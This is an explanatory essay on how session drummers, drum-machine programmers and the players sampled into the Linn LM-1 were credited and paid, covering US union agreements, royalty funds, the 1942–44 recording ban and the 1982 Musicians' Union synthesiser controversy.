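# Credit and payment for programmed drums and samples in recorded music, and what they suggest for generative AI

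## Who is paid for a record, and for what

On many popular records made since about 1980, no drummer played the drum part. Someone programmed a machine to play it or copied it from an older record. Both practices raised questions the music business had rarely faced: who made the part, who is credited for it, and who is paid. Record companies, unions, instrument makers and courts answered these questions piecemeal over some forty years, and their answers are inconsistent. Generative AI, software that produces new music after training on existing recordings, raised the same questions again in the 2020s.

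All of those answers build on how the business already paid people for records. Hired players had a fixed place in that system, very different from the songwriter's or the singer's.

### Two copyrights

An American record normally carries two copyrights. One covers the composition, which is the song as written, with its melody, harmony and words. The other covers the sound recording, or master, which is one particular recorded performance. Abramson explains the difference in *Digital Sampling and the Recording Musician*, a 1999 law-review note, using the Beatles' "Yesterday". The song has a single composition copyright however many people record it, and each new version has its own sound recording copyright. A recording can have copyright even if the composition has none, as with a new recording of a Mozart symphony. The songwriter or a publishing company usually holds the composition copyright,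 and the record company usually holds the recording copyright because the artist's contract assigns it to the company.

A hired player has no obvious claim under either copyright. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the union for instrumentalists in the United States and Canada, traces this to the Copyright Act of 1909, which gave composers a royalty when others used their work but gave performers nothing.

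### The money from one track

A hypothetical pop track earns $100,000 from streaming. A songwriter wrote it, a singer with a record deal is the featured artist, a label paid for the recording, and a drummer came in for an afternoon. The shares in a breakdown of streaming income on the UK Parliament committees site would divide the money as follows.

| Recipient | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming service | 30% | $30,000 |
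| Label | 38.5% | $38,500 |
| Featured artist | 16.5% | $16,500 |
| Songwriter | 10.5% | $10,500 |
| Publisher | 4.5% | $4,500 |
| Drummer | 0% | $0 |

The artist's line assumes a royalty of 30% of what the label takes in, though contracts vary. It also overstates what most artists receive. Schaffner (2004), in *Studio Artists May Be Owed Money*, warned union members that royalty musicians who aren't stars probably receive little beyond their up-front payments.

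The drummer is a session musician, who performs on somebody else's record for a fee and has no royalty contract. American statutes call such players "non-featured musicians". If the label has signed the Sound Recording Labor Agreement (SRLA), the American Federation of Musicians' (AFM) contract with the major record companies, it owes her at least scale, the minimum fee. The union's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Musician Packet* (2026) lists scale as $488.29 for a three-hour session producing up to 15 minutes of music. That rate was set to run to 31 July 2026, and to continue after that until the union ratified an increase. The label also pays 14.09% of the wage ($68.80) into her pension fund and $30 towards health cover, bringing the total cost of the session to $587.09.

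A session drummer's fee depends closely on the work she does. She gets $17 for carrying her own kit to the studio by private transport. If she records a tambourine part on top of her drums, the label owes what it would have owed a second player. If she is the only musician at the session, her scale doubles. The fee does not depend on the track's success. At the shares in the table, the singer's royalty exceeds the drummer's wage once the track has earned about $2,960, and the difference grows as the track earns more. The usual defence of this arrangement is that if the track flops, the drummer still has her $488.29, while the singer may get nothing.

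She also owns none of the recording. Article 26 of the American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement* (2020) makes everything she records a work made for hire. Under American copyright law, the employer is therefore the author and holds the rights from the start. The label may exploit the recording "in any and all media, whether now known or hereafter invented". Where work made for hire does not apply, a label can get much the same rights through an assignment, a contract in which the performer transfers whatever rights she has.

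British performers, for example, have a legal right to consent to the copying and sale of recordings of their performances, and can assign that right to a record company. Those who assigned it without any recurring payment can qualify for supplementary money, but only once a recording enters its extended term of protection. Recordings from 1963 were the first to enter that term, in 2014. PPL, the British body that licenses recordings for broadcast and public playing, administers the payments.

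She also gets no share of the composition, because the music business normally treats a drum part as performance rather than songwriting, and AFM agreements do not cover composition.

A session drummer can receive some further payments after the session. If the label licenses the track for a purpose outside the SRLA, such as a film, the agreement calls this a new use, and the players on the track generally get what they would have earned by recording for that purpose. If the singer tours with the recorded drums and no drummer, the drummer on the record gets $170 a show plus a pension contribution, or a lump sum of $5,000 for six months. The SRLA also sets a flat fee for sampling. Digital radio, where the listener cannot choose the track, is a separate source of money. MusicRow's *AFM SAG-AFTRA Fund Makes Record Breaking Distribution of $70 Million* (2021) describes a fund that distributed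 $70 million to non-featured performers in one year, without asking them to join or register. The drummer gets no direct payment from the streams in the invented example, because listeners pick the song.

### Drum machines, sequencers and samplers

That drummer was at least in the room. Three kinds of equipment let producers do without her.

A drum machine has a set of percussion sounds and a memory for patterns. The user typically divides a bar into steps, often sixteen, and marks the steps on which the bass drum, snare and cymbals should play. The machine repeats the bar at a steady tempo, and the user strings bars together into a song. Some machines generate their sounds with electronic circuits, and others play back short recordings of real drums. Many also move hits tapped by hand to the nearest step. Abramson quotes a 1987 magazine article as saying that this timing correction lets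 someone who has never played a drum operate the machine.

A sequencer stores instructions for which notes to play, when, how loudly and for how long, and sends them to an instrument that makes the sound. A shared format called MIDI (musical instrument digital interface) lets a computer, keyboard or drum pad control sounds in a separate device. Because the performance exists only as instructions, a producer can correct one late hit or replace every snare with a different one long after the programmer has finished. A drum machine is in effect a small sequencer with its own sounds, and the SRLA counts anyone who programs either one as an instrumental musician.

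A sampler records sound into digital memory and plays it back when someone presses a key or a sequencer sends a note. The user can trim the recording, loop part of it to make a long tone, or assign it to a keyboard at different pitches, so that one recorded trumpet note can be played as a whole scale.

Payment for a sampled sound depends largely on where the sound came from. An instrument sample is a short recording, often of a single hit, made for use in a machine or sound library. Players who know that purpose can in principle bargain over the job, but they don't always know it. Abramson reports that producers sometimes hired musicians to play notes into a microphone, then used the sounds at later sessions without paying them. A record sample is a passage copied from a released recording into a new one. MC Hammer's "U Can't Touch This" uses two bars of Rick James's "Super Freak", and many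 rap records use the drum beat from James Brown's "Funky Drummer". The original players finished their session long before the sampling, and someone else normally owns the recording.

A plain snare hit copied from a record can sound exactly like one that a producer recorded fresh, so listeners cannot always tell which kind of sample they are hearing. Abramson nonetheless thought record samples were the greater danger to players, because with them "the musician is being replaced with himself". A copied violin passage includes the violinist's phrasing, which a keyboard's violin sound lacks, so the producer loses nothing by not hiring anyone.

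### The recording ban of 1942 to 1944

Musicians had made the same complaint about records themselves. James Petrillo, president of the AFM from 1940 to 1958, made it in 1955 about radio stations that played discs instead of hiring bands. He said that the iceman did not create the refrigerator and the coachman did not build the automobile, and that nowhere else "does the workman create the machine which destroys him". A musician plays into a recorder, he argued, and before long the station manager has all his music on disc and no longer needs him.

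By then Petrillo had twice stopped his members from recording. Chung's *The Day the Music Stopped*, an episode of the podcast *One Year*, describes how the first ban came about. Some 22,000 musicians had once accompanied silent films in American cinemas. Sound film eliminated most of those jobs; in Chicago the number of accompanists fell from about 2,000 to 125 by the mid-1930s. Jukeboxes then replaced musicians in bars, and records replaced them on the radio. By June 1942 more than half of the AFM's 138,000 members were out of work, and on 1 August the union's members stopped making records. The labels had stockpiled songs through July. When those ran short, the labels backed singers with choirs, since singers did not belong to the union.

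In February 1943, Petrillo demanded that the labels pay the union a royalty on every record sold, which the union would spend on hiring unemployed musicians to play free concerts. The three companies that controlled about 90% of the market called this socialistic, and asked why they should support people who had never worked for them. The objection had some force as a matter of contract, but it didn't address the harm Petrillo was complaining about. The label had paid the trumpeter who played on a record, but it had no contract with the trumpeter who lost a radio job to that record, and he received nothing.

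Decca, which had nearly run out of new recordings, accepted the union's terms in September 1943. More than a hundred small companies also accepted them, but RCA Victor and Columbia held out until 11 November 1944. The Motion Picture Herald (1944) reported fees ranging from a quarter of a cent on a 25-cent record to two cents on a $2 record, or 1% of the price in both cases.

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 made the scheme unlawful by barring employers from paying money to unions except for jointly run welfare and pension funds. The AFM called a second strike in January 1948. According to the Music Performance Trust Fund (MPTF), the strike lasted 11 months and ended when both sides agreed to place the money in the MPTF, an independent fund.

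### Two funds and a formula

The MPTF receives a royalty from the labels and spends it on live music. Under the trust agreement printed with the 2017–2020 SRLA, the concerts must be free to attend, the players must earn local union scale, and the trustee must aim to spend at least 90% of the available money each year. Musicians can earn from the fund without ever having made a record, and a musician whose drumming is on a million-selling record has no special claim to the money.

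The fund has also depended heavily on physical sales, because labels owe it nothing on downloads. *Cracking the Digital Code* (2009), from Local 802 AFM, the union's New York branch, said the fund was using up its money. The fund survived, and the MPTF's *Our Mission* reports thousands of free programmes a year and names the three major labels as its leading funders.

The Special Payments Fund pays musicians who play on records. The AFM and the record companies set it up in 1964, according to CFM Local 820, a Canadian branch of the union. Labels pay in roughly half of one per cent of a record's list price, but several allowances reduce the amount on which this is calculated. For a CD, the 2017–2020 agreement counts no more than $10.98 of the price, takes off 30% for packaging, and lets the label treat a quarter of the discs as free copies. The label therefore pays about three cents a disc.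 That fits Local 802 AFM's example, in which a million Carrie Underwood CDs brought the fund about $30,000. A million downloads of one of her singles brought in about $3,850. Labels pay nothing on the first 25,000 copies of an album, and their obligation ends after ten calendar years, counting the year of release.

Under the same agreement, labels contribute 0.36% of their worldwide streaming receipts, with a floor and a ceiling tied to American receipts. Most of this money goes to the union's pension fund, which is paid first, and that portion isn't credited to any particular player. On the invented track, the label took in $55,000 before paying the singer, so the basic rate would yield $198. The major labels pay an agreed lump sum, totaling $6 million for 2019. If a company's calculated contribution exceeds its share of that sum, two-thirds of the excess goes to the Special Payments Fund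 and one-third to the MPTF.

The Special Payments Fund pools its money and divides it among players by formula, without working out who played on the records that brought it in. Each player's share depends on her scale wages over the previous five calendar years. The latest year counts in full, and the earlier ones at 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. The administrator divides her total weighted wages by the total for all players. The American Federation of Musicians agreement includes this worked example.

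| Calendar year | Weight | Player's wages | Weighted | All players' wages | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 100% | $500 | $500 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| One year earlier | 80% | $1,000 | $800 | $90,000 | $72,000 |
| Two years earlier | 60% | $700 | $420 | $70,000 | $42,000 |
| Three years earlier | 40% | $0 | $0 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Four years earlier | 20% | $300 | $60 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
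| Total | | | $1,780 | | $244,000 |

The player receives 1,780/244,000 of the pot, or about $730 of every $100,000.

The formula is easy to run because the wage records already exist, but it does not account for sales. Two drummers who earned the same wages get the same cheque, even if one played on a hit and the other on a failure. A hit can pay into the fund for ten years, but the session behind it counts towards the drummer's share for only five, so the money from later sales goes to musicians who worked more recently. Because the weights apply to session wages, a drummer who loses a session to a machine loses the fee and also, over the next five years, the part of the pool that the fee would have earned her.

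## How the British and American musicians' unions answered the drum machine

Musicians' unions tried both to keep the drum machine out and to get its programmers paid as players. In May 1982 a London branch of the British Musicians' Union (MU) voted for a ban on drum machines and synthesisers, which writers still wrongly describe as a ban by the whole union. In the United States, local branches of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) also tried to keep electronic instruments out of some live venues. For studio recording, however, the union's Sound Recording Labor Agreement (SRLA) counts a programmer as an instrumental musician, so the label owes her a wage for each part she makes. That wage can be substantial, but the drummer she replaces gets nothing, and the agreement binds only labels that have signed it.

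### Robot drummers

*Beatbox*, a doctoral thesis on the drum machine (Smith, 2024), describes a warning about "robot drummers" that Britain's Musicians' Union (MU) issued in 1967, long before drum machines could be programmed. The robots were rhythm machines such as the Wurlitzer SideMan of 1959, a large cabinet in which a motor turned a wheel of electrical contacts that set off percussion sounds. Early rhythm machines played only fixed patterns, such as a waltz or a bossa nova. Smith notes that they accompanied lounge players and organists and seldom appeared on records, so they threatened drummers in hotel bars more than session drummers.

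That changed after 1978, when Roland released the CR-78, whose microprocessor let users store their own rhythms. Roland advertised it the following year with a picture of two bored musicians waiting for Louie, their habitually late drummer. Roland wrote that drum machines "may not replace the drummers of the world" but would make drummers' inconsistencies easier to live with.

Long before the drum machine, the MU had lost most of its members to another technology. Martin Cloonan and John Williamson, who wrote the union's history, recall in Scottish Left Review's *Music lessons for the movement?* that it shrank from around 20,000 members to under 7,000 after sound film put cinema orchestras out of work. The union fought the talkies, lost, and almost went bankrupt. Cloonan and Williamson think the defeat made it cautious. It generally tried to get some employment out of later technologies or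 to limit the losses. The clearest example is its response to records on the radio. At the union's insistence, the licensing body PPL limited how much recorded music stations could play. These "needletime" agreements lasted more than fifty years, until a competition inquiry in 1988 judged them a restraint of trade.

Sometimes the union went further. *Under suspicion* (Roy, 2023) uses archive papers to reconstruct the MU's embargo, from 1965 to 1978, on recording library music, the stock music that film and television producers license ready-made. A ban on synthesisers would therefore not have been out of character, which may be one reason people have so readily believed the 1982 story.

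### The Central London vote

Barry Manilow toured Britain in January 1982 with synthesiser players covering parts that an orchestra had played on his previous tour. On 23 May, the Musicians' Union's Central London Branch passed a motion calling for a ban on drum machines, synthesisers and anything else electronic that was "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments". MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths* takes this account of the motion from the writer Dylan Jones. According to Jones, the members were particularly worried about West End theatre, where they pictured orchestra pits full of "technicians".

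According to this account, the branch was mainly concerned about live work. Manilow's show was performed on stage, the branch feared losing work in theatres, and the musicians at risk mostly played strings or brass. The branch objected to drum machines as part of a general case against imitation.

Imitation would have been an awkward test for deciding which devices to ban. *Stick To The Beat* (Dalla Riva, 2025), an excerpt from a book on hit songs, compares two of the decade's best-known drum machines. Roland's TR-808 generated its sounds electronically, and many artists liked it because it did not sound like a drum kit. The LinnDrum played back recordings of real drums. The motion named drum machines outright, so it would presumably have banned both. A synthesiser could pass for a string section in one song and sound like no known instrument in the next, so a ban on devices that could imitate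 an instrument would have covered nearly every synthesiser on sale, however its owner used it.

The Central London branch could not make policy for the union. The union does that at a conference, where the Executive Committee reports on its work and delegates put forward motions supporting or criticising it (Williamson and Cloonan, *Introduction* to *Players' Work Time*, their history of the MU, 2016). Central London was also one of many branches; the University of Stirling's *Musicians’ Union Archive* holds the records of more than 70. Duxson's *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* (2022) reports that the branch's motion never became official policy and that in November the Executive Committee passed a "much more nuanced" resolution on the use of synthesisers.

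MusicRadar agrees on the first point, citing the historians' website, but describes the November resolution as one to ban synths. This contradicts Duxson's account, and neither source quotes the resolution. Duxson's account is more likely to be right, because the historians could hardly have written that a ban was never policy if the committee that ran the union had resolved on one. Cloonan and Williamson also say that people have "often wrongly accused" the MU of trying to ban new technology. The committee may instead have asked for conditions on when employers could use synthesisers in place of players, but that is a guess based on the union's record.

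Later accounts of the story contain errors. MusicRadar and Duxson both say the union lifted its ban in the late 1990s, but the union had no ban, and MusicRadar admits that it found no report of anybody enforcing one. MusicRadar gives the year as 1997, when the MU also began admitting DJs, so later accounts may have confused the two. Four Four's *On this day in 1982 the music industry tried to ban synthesisers* (2026) says "delegates" voted for the motion, which suggests a national conference. The MU's conference meets every two years, and counting back from the one in 2015 puts the nearest meetings in 1981 and 1983 rather than 1982, assuming the cycle never changed.

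Synthesiser players, many of them MU members, were furious. Some formed their own short-lived organisation, the Union of Sound Synthesists. Parts of the music press began calling the MU's Central London members "MU loonies".

The players had a reasonable case. Manilow had hired different musicians rather than simply replacing his old ones with a machine, so a ban would have taken work from one group of members to give it to another. Cloonan and Williamson put the share of MU members with a full-time salaried post at only 5–10%, so most members depend on individual bookings, and a job one player loses often goes to another. The players also resented the word "technicians". The Christian Science Monitor's *Synthesizers*, a report from a 1980s conference of electronic musicians, described serious players who deplored the idea that they were mere technicians and said the technology meant nothing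 in the hands of an inept musician.

### A picket in Oakland

American branches did more than pass motions. In 1984 Don Lewis arrived for work at the Hyatt Convention Center in Oakland, California, and found pickets from Local 6 of the AFM outside. He assumed they were protesting against the Hyatt until he read their signs, which named him as a non-union musician and called him unfair to the union.

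Lewis performed alone on what he called the Live Electronic Orchestra, a Hammond organ joined to a bank of synthesisers. According to Dalla Riva, the union had already reprimanded him for playing solo at the Claremont Hotel, which was supposed to employ at least six musicians at a time. Such a minimum protects jobs regardless of how many players the music needs, and it looked absurd when one man could sound like a full band. Lewis had left the AFM for a rival, the National Association of Orchestra Leaders, which helped him file an unfair labour practice charge alleging that the AFM was illegally trying to force him to rejoin. An administrative law judge dismissed the complaint in 1985. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that decision in 1992, but by then Lewis had put his instrument into storage and was supporting his family by other means.

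Lewis had also helped to create the machines that drummers feared. He started out playing the organ in a Denver bar that had no space for a percussionist, so he took no drummer's job when he used the organ's built-in rhythm machine as accompaniment. He rewired it to play beats beyond the presets. Ikutaro Kakehashi, who founded Roland in 1972, later hired him to work on the first programmable drum machines.

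The national union shared Local 6's fears. In 1984 the AFM's president, Victor Fuentealba, told CBS News that manufacturers kept refining electronic instruments to the point where listeners could not tell them from live players. CBS also reported that unions were negotiating contracts to stop synthesisers from replacing traditional instruments.

### The programmer as a musician

Article 2 of the SRLA lists whom the agreement covers. Under a note to the article on electronic music, a person who "causes a computer or sequencing device" to make sound for a record is an instrumental musician, as is someone who does so with a synthesiser or any other instrument. This applies whatever method the person uses, including a typing keyboard, a mouse, a piano-style keyboard, electronic drum and wind controllers, and MIDI data from a composer's or arranger's computer. The note also covers recording formats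 that nobody has yet developed.

Under the AFM's note, someone who draws a drum pattern on a screen with a mouse therefore has the same standing as someone who plays the kit. The Central London members had imagined technicians replacing musicians, whereas the note counts the technician as a musician. Read literally, it might even cover someone who types a prompt into an AI music generator, though its drafters are very unlikely to have had that in mind. The singers' contract with the labels instead limits the word "artist" to humans.

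The agreement also lets a producer, or anyone else acting for the company, go on the session report, but only if he or she actually performs a musical service. Under the wording of the note, programming the hi-hats counts as performing, so the label owes a producer union scale for doing that but not for supervising alone.

The note appears undated in the 2017–2020 agreement. It mentions MIDI, which manufacturers introduced in 1983, so its present wording can't be much older than that. Its old-fashioned phrase "phonograph recording" doesn't help to date it, since the agreement still uses "phonograph record" for downloads. *Recording Musicians Improve Wages, Health Contributions* (2002), in Allegro, the magazine of the union's New York branch, reports that the union and the labels renamed the Phonograph Record Labor Agreement in a deal of November 2001, to reflect changes in recording technology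 and in how people play music. That would have been a natural time to define a programmer as a musician, but the article lists the deal's main changes without mentioning the definition. The note could date from the 1980s, when Fuentealba was warning about synthesisers, or from decades later.

Because the definition covers programmers, a label cannot avoid union scale or pension and health contributions by replacing a drummer with a programmer. The programmer costs at least as much per session as the drummer did, which removes one reason for the label to prefer a machine. The union kept the wage for the drum part, but that wage goes to whoever makes the part, so the drummer gains nothing from the definition unless he learns to program.

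### Doubles and parts

A programmer usually programs more than one part, such as drums, a bass line and strings. The agreement has two ways of paying a musician who covers more than one instrument.

A musician who switches between instruments during a session is doubling. The label adds 20% of the session rate for the first extra instrument and 15% for each one after that. At the American union's 2026 scale of $488.29 for three hours, this comes to $97.66 for the first and $73.24 for each one after. A standard drum kit of bass drum, snare, tom-toms and cymbals counts as one instrument, so a drummer earns extra for also playing the timpani but not for moving around the kit.

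One doubling rule applies when a player uses an electronic device "attached or applied" to her instrument to simulate other instruments in addition to its normal sound. The examples in the text include dividers and octave multipliers, which can make a saxophonist sound as though a second horn were playing along an octave away. A saxophonist who uses one for a session earns the extra $97.66. The rule does not cover a standalone drum machine, which is not attached to an instrument, so the programmer's pay depends on other rules.

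The more expensive method is for multiple parts. The American Federation of Musicians tells members this means recording one part and then another on top, so that the result could only have come from two musicians playing at once. The label then owes what it would have owed if separate musicians had played the parts. A percussionist who switches from drums to congas in the second verse has doubled. If she records congas over her own drums, she has made a second part, and the label owes five times as much for the congas as it would for doubling.

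Suppose a label hires one programmer for three hours. She programs a drum part, then adds a synthesiser bass line. As the only musician there, she is the leader and gets double scale, plus one ordinary wage for the bass line.

| | Drums only | Drums and bass line |
|---|---|---|
| Double scale as leader | $976.58 | $976.58 |
| Second part | – | $488.29 |
| Wages | $976.58 | $1,464.87 |
| Pension contribution (14.09%) | $137.60 | $206.40 |
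| Health contribution | $30.00 | $55.00 |
| Cost to the label | $1,144.18 | $1,726.27 |

Two people doing the same work, one of them as leader, would cost $1,731.27. The label saves $5 by using one person, because the health contribution is $25 for an extra part and $30 for an extra musician. This leaves little financial reason to replace two players with one. A clause that caps anyone's scale at double the ordinary rate does not seem to change this calculation. It appears among the rules on leaders and contractors (the contractor books and supervises a large group), and is evidently meant to stop someone who does both jobs from collecting both premiums. If the cap applied to parts, every musician working alone would lose the payment that the multiple-parts rule provides.

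In the 2001 deal, the labels agreed to pay a health contribution on overdubs at the same rate as on any additional service, then $15.50. This contribution matters more than its size suggests, because the union expected it to bring into its health plan many musicians who did a lot of overdubbing but had never qualified. These could include programmers working alone, who do little besides overdubbing.

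One weakness of the rule is that it counts parts rather than the musicians they replace. If the programmer plays one string line on a keyboard with a full orchestral sound, she receives one payment for one part, even if the label would otherwise have hired twenty violinists. Manilow's synthesiser players would have been cheap under this rule for the same reason. A drum pattern that includes a tambourine and a cowbell is harder to classify, since the programmer may enter everything at once without recording one part over another. The test of whether two musicians would have been needed favours her, but the label could answer that she gave a single performance.

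Part M of the agreement's wage rules also covers the musicians who first played on the track. The label may add instruments or vocals at a later session without paying those musicians more. For example, a guitarist and bassist who recorded with a live drummer are owed nothing extra if someone adds programmed percussion a month later.

A separate rule covers royalty artists, meaning musicians whose record contracts pay them at least 3% of the list price or something equivalent. They get one basic session rate per song, however many parts they play. If a singer with a record deal programs the drums, bass and keyboards on her own song, the label owes her $488.29. A hired programmer working alone would earn $1,953.16 for those three parts in one session. The singer gets less because she can expect royalties, but as a result the AFM's pricing does little to discourage artists from doing the programming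 themselves, which is the most common way for a drummer to lose a job.

### How much session work disappeared

Drummers and other players certainly lost sessions to machines, though nobody seems to know how many. Abramson's 1999 article is a useful collection of reports, most of them from newspapers and a history of the AFM, of synthesisers displacing players on records, in advertising jingles and in film and television soundtracks. None of the reports gives a figure for the studio losses.

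The only figure that comes close is from Atlantic City, where by 1989 the casinos had reportedly replaced at least half the musicians they employed ten years earlier with tapes and synthesisers. But that figure is for live work, covers bands made up mostly of other musicians rather than drummers, and includes jobs lost to tapes, which had nothing to do with programming. A Las Vegas hotel's claim that it would save $1 million a year on one show is even less useful, because that show had switched to taped music.

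By contrast, the MU's Glasgow secretary could count the musicians who lost work as Scottish cinemas converted to sound film. Izod's *Screen Tests* draws on that count. In September 1929, 70 musicians were out of work in Scotland and 14 cinemas had sound equipment. A year later, between 480 and 500 were out of work and only 27 cinemas still had to convert. By January 1931 the conversion was practically complete. The secretary could count these losses because each was a regular job in a known building, and it ended when the equipment arrived. A session drummer has no such job to lose. She gets fewer calls from producers, and no one records the calls they decide not to make.

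Some cases do show how musicians lost work. Roger Linn, who designed the LinnDrum, told Dalla Riva that before drum machines, the producer Giorgio Moroder would record a drummer playing a simple beat for about 20 minutes and then write songs over the recording. A machine does that job perfectly well, and it is hard to imagine anyone still hiring a drummer for it. Abramson describes a different pressure in film and television, where production companies often paid composers one fee for both writing and recording, so composers kept more of the money if they hired fewer players. By the late 1980s, a composer with a home studio could work without hiring any.

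In other cases it's unclear whether any drummer lost work. Smith reports that when a magazine asked Martin Gore of Depeche Mode what a drum machine offered that a live drummer did not, Gore couldn't answer. The band had only ever used machines, so one could count all of its tracks as lost sessions, or none of them. Smith concludes that drum machines did not make drummers obsolete, but that bands no longer necessarily needed a drummer and producers could do without an expensive session player. Some producers used both. Dalla Riva points out that several of Quincy Jones's productions for Michael Jackson, including "Bad", combine a drummer with a drum machine.

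Dalla Riva also gives a statistic on the spread of machine timing, based on Spotify's tempo estimates. Spotify rates its confidence in each estimate, and the rating is generally higher when the beat is steadier. On the company's playlists of hits by decade, average confidence rises from 30% for the 1950s to 70% for the 1980s. That is a large change in how records sounded, but a poor measure of employment. The playlists are selections, and the rise covers three decades, of which only the last had programmable drum machines in wide use. Dalla Riva also attributes part of the rise to human drummers who learned to play as rigidly as the machines and were still getting hired.

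He also argues that technology helped the music industry grow much bigger between the 1940s and the 1980s by making production cheaper. MusicRadar similarly points out that many more people can now make music. Both are probably right about the industry, but neither shows that session players shared in the growth, and records became cheaper to make partly because less was spent on session players. MusicRadar's one example of new work is an orchestra that its writer watched recording sounds for a software library in Berlin. None of the players, who were being paid for the session, complained about technology taking their jobs.

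The AFM's session reports, which list the musicians, the date, the hours, and any doubles or overdubs, might be better evidence. A researcher who could go through the reports from 1978 to 1990 might at least see whether drummers' bookings fell, but the reports would not show the programming that never went through the union.

### Programming outside the contract

A large share of it probably didn't. There seems to be no published estimate, and the reasons for thinking the share is large are indirect.

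The SRLA binds an employer only after it has signed, and the union advises musicians to check before accepting a job. Much of the early programming was done away from the companies that had signed. Smith describes new labels and distribution networks forming around genres that relied on electronic instruments, and a solo artist with a drum machine could record in a bedroom without an employer. Allegro mentions that a number of new, smaller labels had signed by 2001, and the union eased its low-budget terms partly for their sake. The rate for three hours on an approved low-budget project is now $274.32. The label also doesn't need a leader for overdubs with one or two musicians, so a lone programmer can miss out on the leader's double scale as well.

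The AFM has taken some of this work out of the main agreement. Its *Joint Venture Recording Agreement* follows from a 2007 convention resolution that exempted self-produced recordings by a solo performer or band from needing an SRLA signatory, provided the musicians used a union-approved joint venture agreement. This is sensible for musicians who employ themselves, since they gain no protection from owing themselves a wage. The union also offers a Single Song Overdub Scale for musicians hired to record from their home studios (American Federation of Musicians, 2024). Another agreement covers records with small print runs and requires the employer to make up the difference to full SRLA rates if a record sells past a set threshold.

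The union has also tried to recruit programmers, a change from the picket line outside Don Lewis's show. AFM Local 47's *Learn about the benefits of union membership for electronic musicians* advertised a talk by the president of the Los Angeles branch at Synthplex, a new synthesiser fair in Burbank, where the branch also had a booth.

Even when a label has signed the agreement, payment depends on somebody filing the session report. A contractor does this for a large session, but a programmer working alone is her own leader and has to file it herself. The form accepts "Home Studio" as the place of recording. In the 2001 talks, a union official gave the labels a presentation on employers who broke the agreement and on the difficulty of getting session contracts filed and musicians paid on time. Under the 2017–2020 agreement, the union must claim in writing within six months of the record's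 release and no later than 18 months after the work was done. If a programmer doesn't file until her track becomes a hit two years after she made it, it is too late to claim her $1,464.87.

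## The drummers whose sounds were built into the Linn drum machines

Every drum part made with a Linn drum machine's own sounds uses recordings of at least one human player. Roger Linn, the Californian guitarist who designed the machines, recorded musicians striking single drums and stored the recordings on chips. A programmer who earned a union wage for the part was therefore arranging drum hits that someone else had played. Art Wood, a Los Angeles session drummer and a friend of Linn's, played most of them. One account says that Linn hired Wood, but no published account seems to give the fee, and none mentions a royalty. When the equipment maker Behringer released a copy of one of the machines in December 2024, the public argument was about whether it should have asked Linn's permission.

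### One stroke on a chip

Linn wanted a drummer for the demos he recorded at home. He says in Sound On Sound's *The Return Of Roger Linn* that he could get by on bass and keyboards but not on drums, and that the drum machines then on sale "sounded like crickets". His LM-1 Drum Computer of 1980 was the first drum machine to use digital recordings of real drums. The Chamberlin Rhythmate of 1949 had played recordings from fourteen tape loops, each holding a complete pattern. Chamberlin made only about ten of them, according to *Linn LM-1 Drum Computer*, a catalogue entry from Canada's National Music Centre.

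Computer memory was very expensive in the late 1970s, so Linn stored one short recording of each drum instead of whole patterns. He built a converter that fed sound into an early computer, wrote a program to control it, and burned the results into memory chips. The converter measured the sound 28,000 times a second and saved each measurement as an eight-bit number, which allows 256 values. Linn used companding, a method from telephone engineering that spaces those values closely for quiet sounds and widely for loud ones. This let eight bits cover both the loud start of a snare hit and the quiet end of its decay.

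At that rate, a half-second snare stroke takes 14,000 bytes. A recording of a drummer playing four bars at 120 beats a minute would last eight seconds and take 224,000 bytes, and the user could play only that one pattern. Linn left the crash and ride cymbals out of the LM-1 because cymbals ring for much longer than drums, and the extra memory would have cost too much.

The machine stores the rhythm separately from the sounds, as a record of when the programmer tapped each key. During playback, a clock runs through that record. Whenever it reaches a snare tap, the machine reads the snare chip from the beginning and turns the numbers back into sound. A three-minute song at 120 beats a minute, with the snare on the second and fourth beats of each bar, plays the same recorded stroke 180 times.

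The drummer therefore contributed the tone, which depends on the drum, its tuning and how he hit it, and the programmer decided when the drum sounded. Drummers had reason to fear for their jobs, because people who couldn't drum could program the machine. Electronics & Music Maker's review, *The Linn LM-1 Drum Computer* (1981), said that someone who was no drummer could get respectable results after an hour or so. The same review called drummers' fears "utterly ridiculous" and argued, fairly, that they had a head start as programmers because they already knew what to play and what to leave out.

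### Who hit the drums

Linn has mostly credited Wood, though his accounts differ on how much Wood played. In a 1985 interview, Linn said Wood had played most of the samples, with handclaps by Tom Petty and the Heartbreakers. He later told Sound On Sound that the sounds "mostly" came from Wood. Then, in Reverb's *Roger Linn on Drum Samples, Prince, and Unlocking Virtuosity in Electronic Music*, an interview that the MIDI Association dates to August 2017, he said "it was all Art". He complained that people preferred myths about the much more famous drummers Steve Gadd, Jeff Porcaro and Dave Garibaldi.

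An older version of Wikipedia's *Linn LM 1* reported that Linn could not recall who had played, and suggested Porcaro or the Motown session drummer James Gadson. The retailer Guitar Center gives the same two names and describes Linn as "not entirely clear". The accounts are so similar that they probably share a source. The 1985 interview deserves more weight, since Linn gave it only five years after the machine came out and has repeatedly named Wood since. The word "all" is probably a slight exaggeration, or refers only to the drums and not the claps.

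Porcaro's name may have stuck because of two true stories. His brother Steve, who played keyboards in the band Toto, suggested that Linn use digital samples, and Jeff himself programmed an LM-1 on Elton John's "Nobody Wins". In Songfacts' *Roger Linn*, Linn called the song probably the most effective use anyone had made of his machines, and said that few people realise it has a drum machine on it.

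### What Wood got for it

Accounts of the recording also conflict, and the difference bears on whether Wood earned a fee. A description of a video about Linn, reposted by Matrixsynth (2025), says that Linn hired Wood, set up the kit in his own closet and recorded the drums one at a time. Another article in Sound On Sound says that Linn booked Wood into a studio. Linn recalled "hilarious" sessions at which the drummer came into the studio, set up, hit a drum once or twice and left. Since Linn's home studio was a room in his house, the closet and the studio could be the same place. A drummer would normally be paid for a booked studio session, but a friend and former bandmate might record in a closet as a favour. The best evidence of payment is the word "hired" in the video description, which suggests that Wood was paid something.

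Linn had little money to pay people with. He told Reverb that he started with a loan of about $20,000 from his father. When that ran out, he drove round with a prototype, collecting 50% deposits on a $5,000 machine. He gave his Porsche as payment to the man who laid out the circuit boards. The drummer's payment is not on record.

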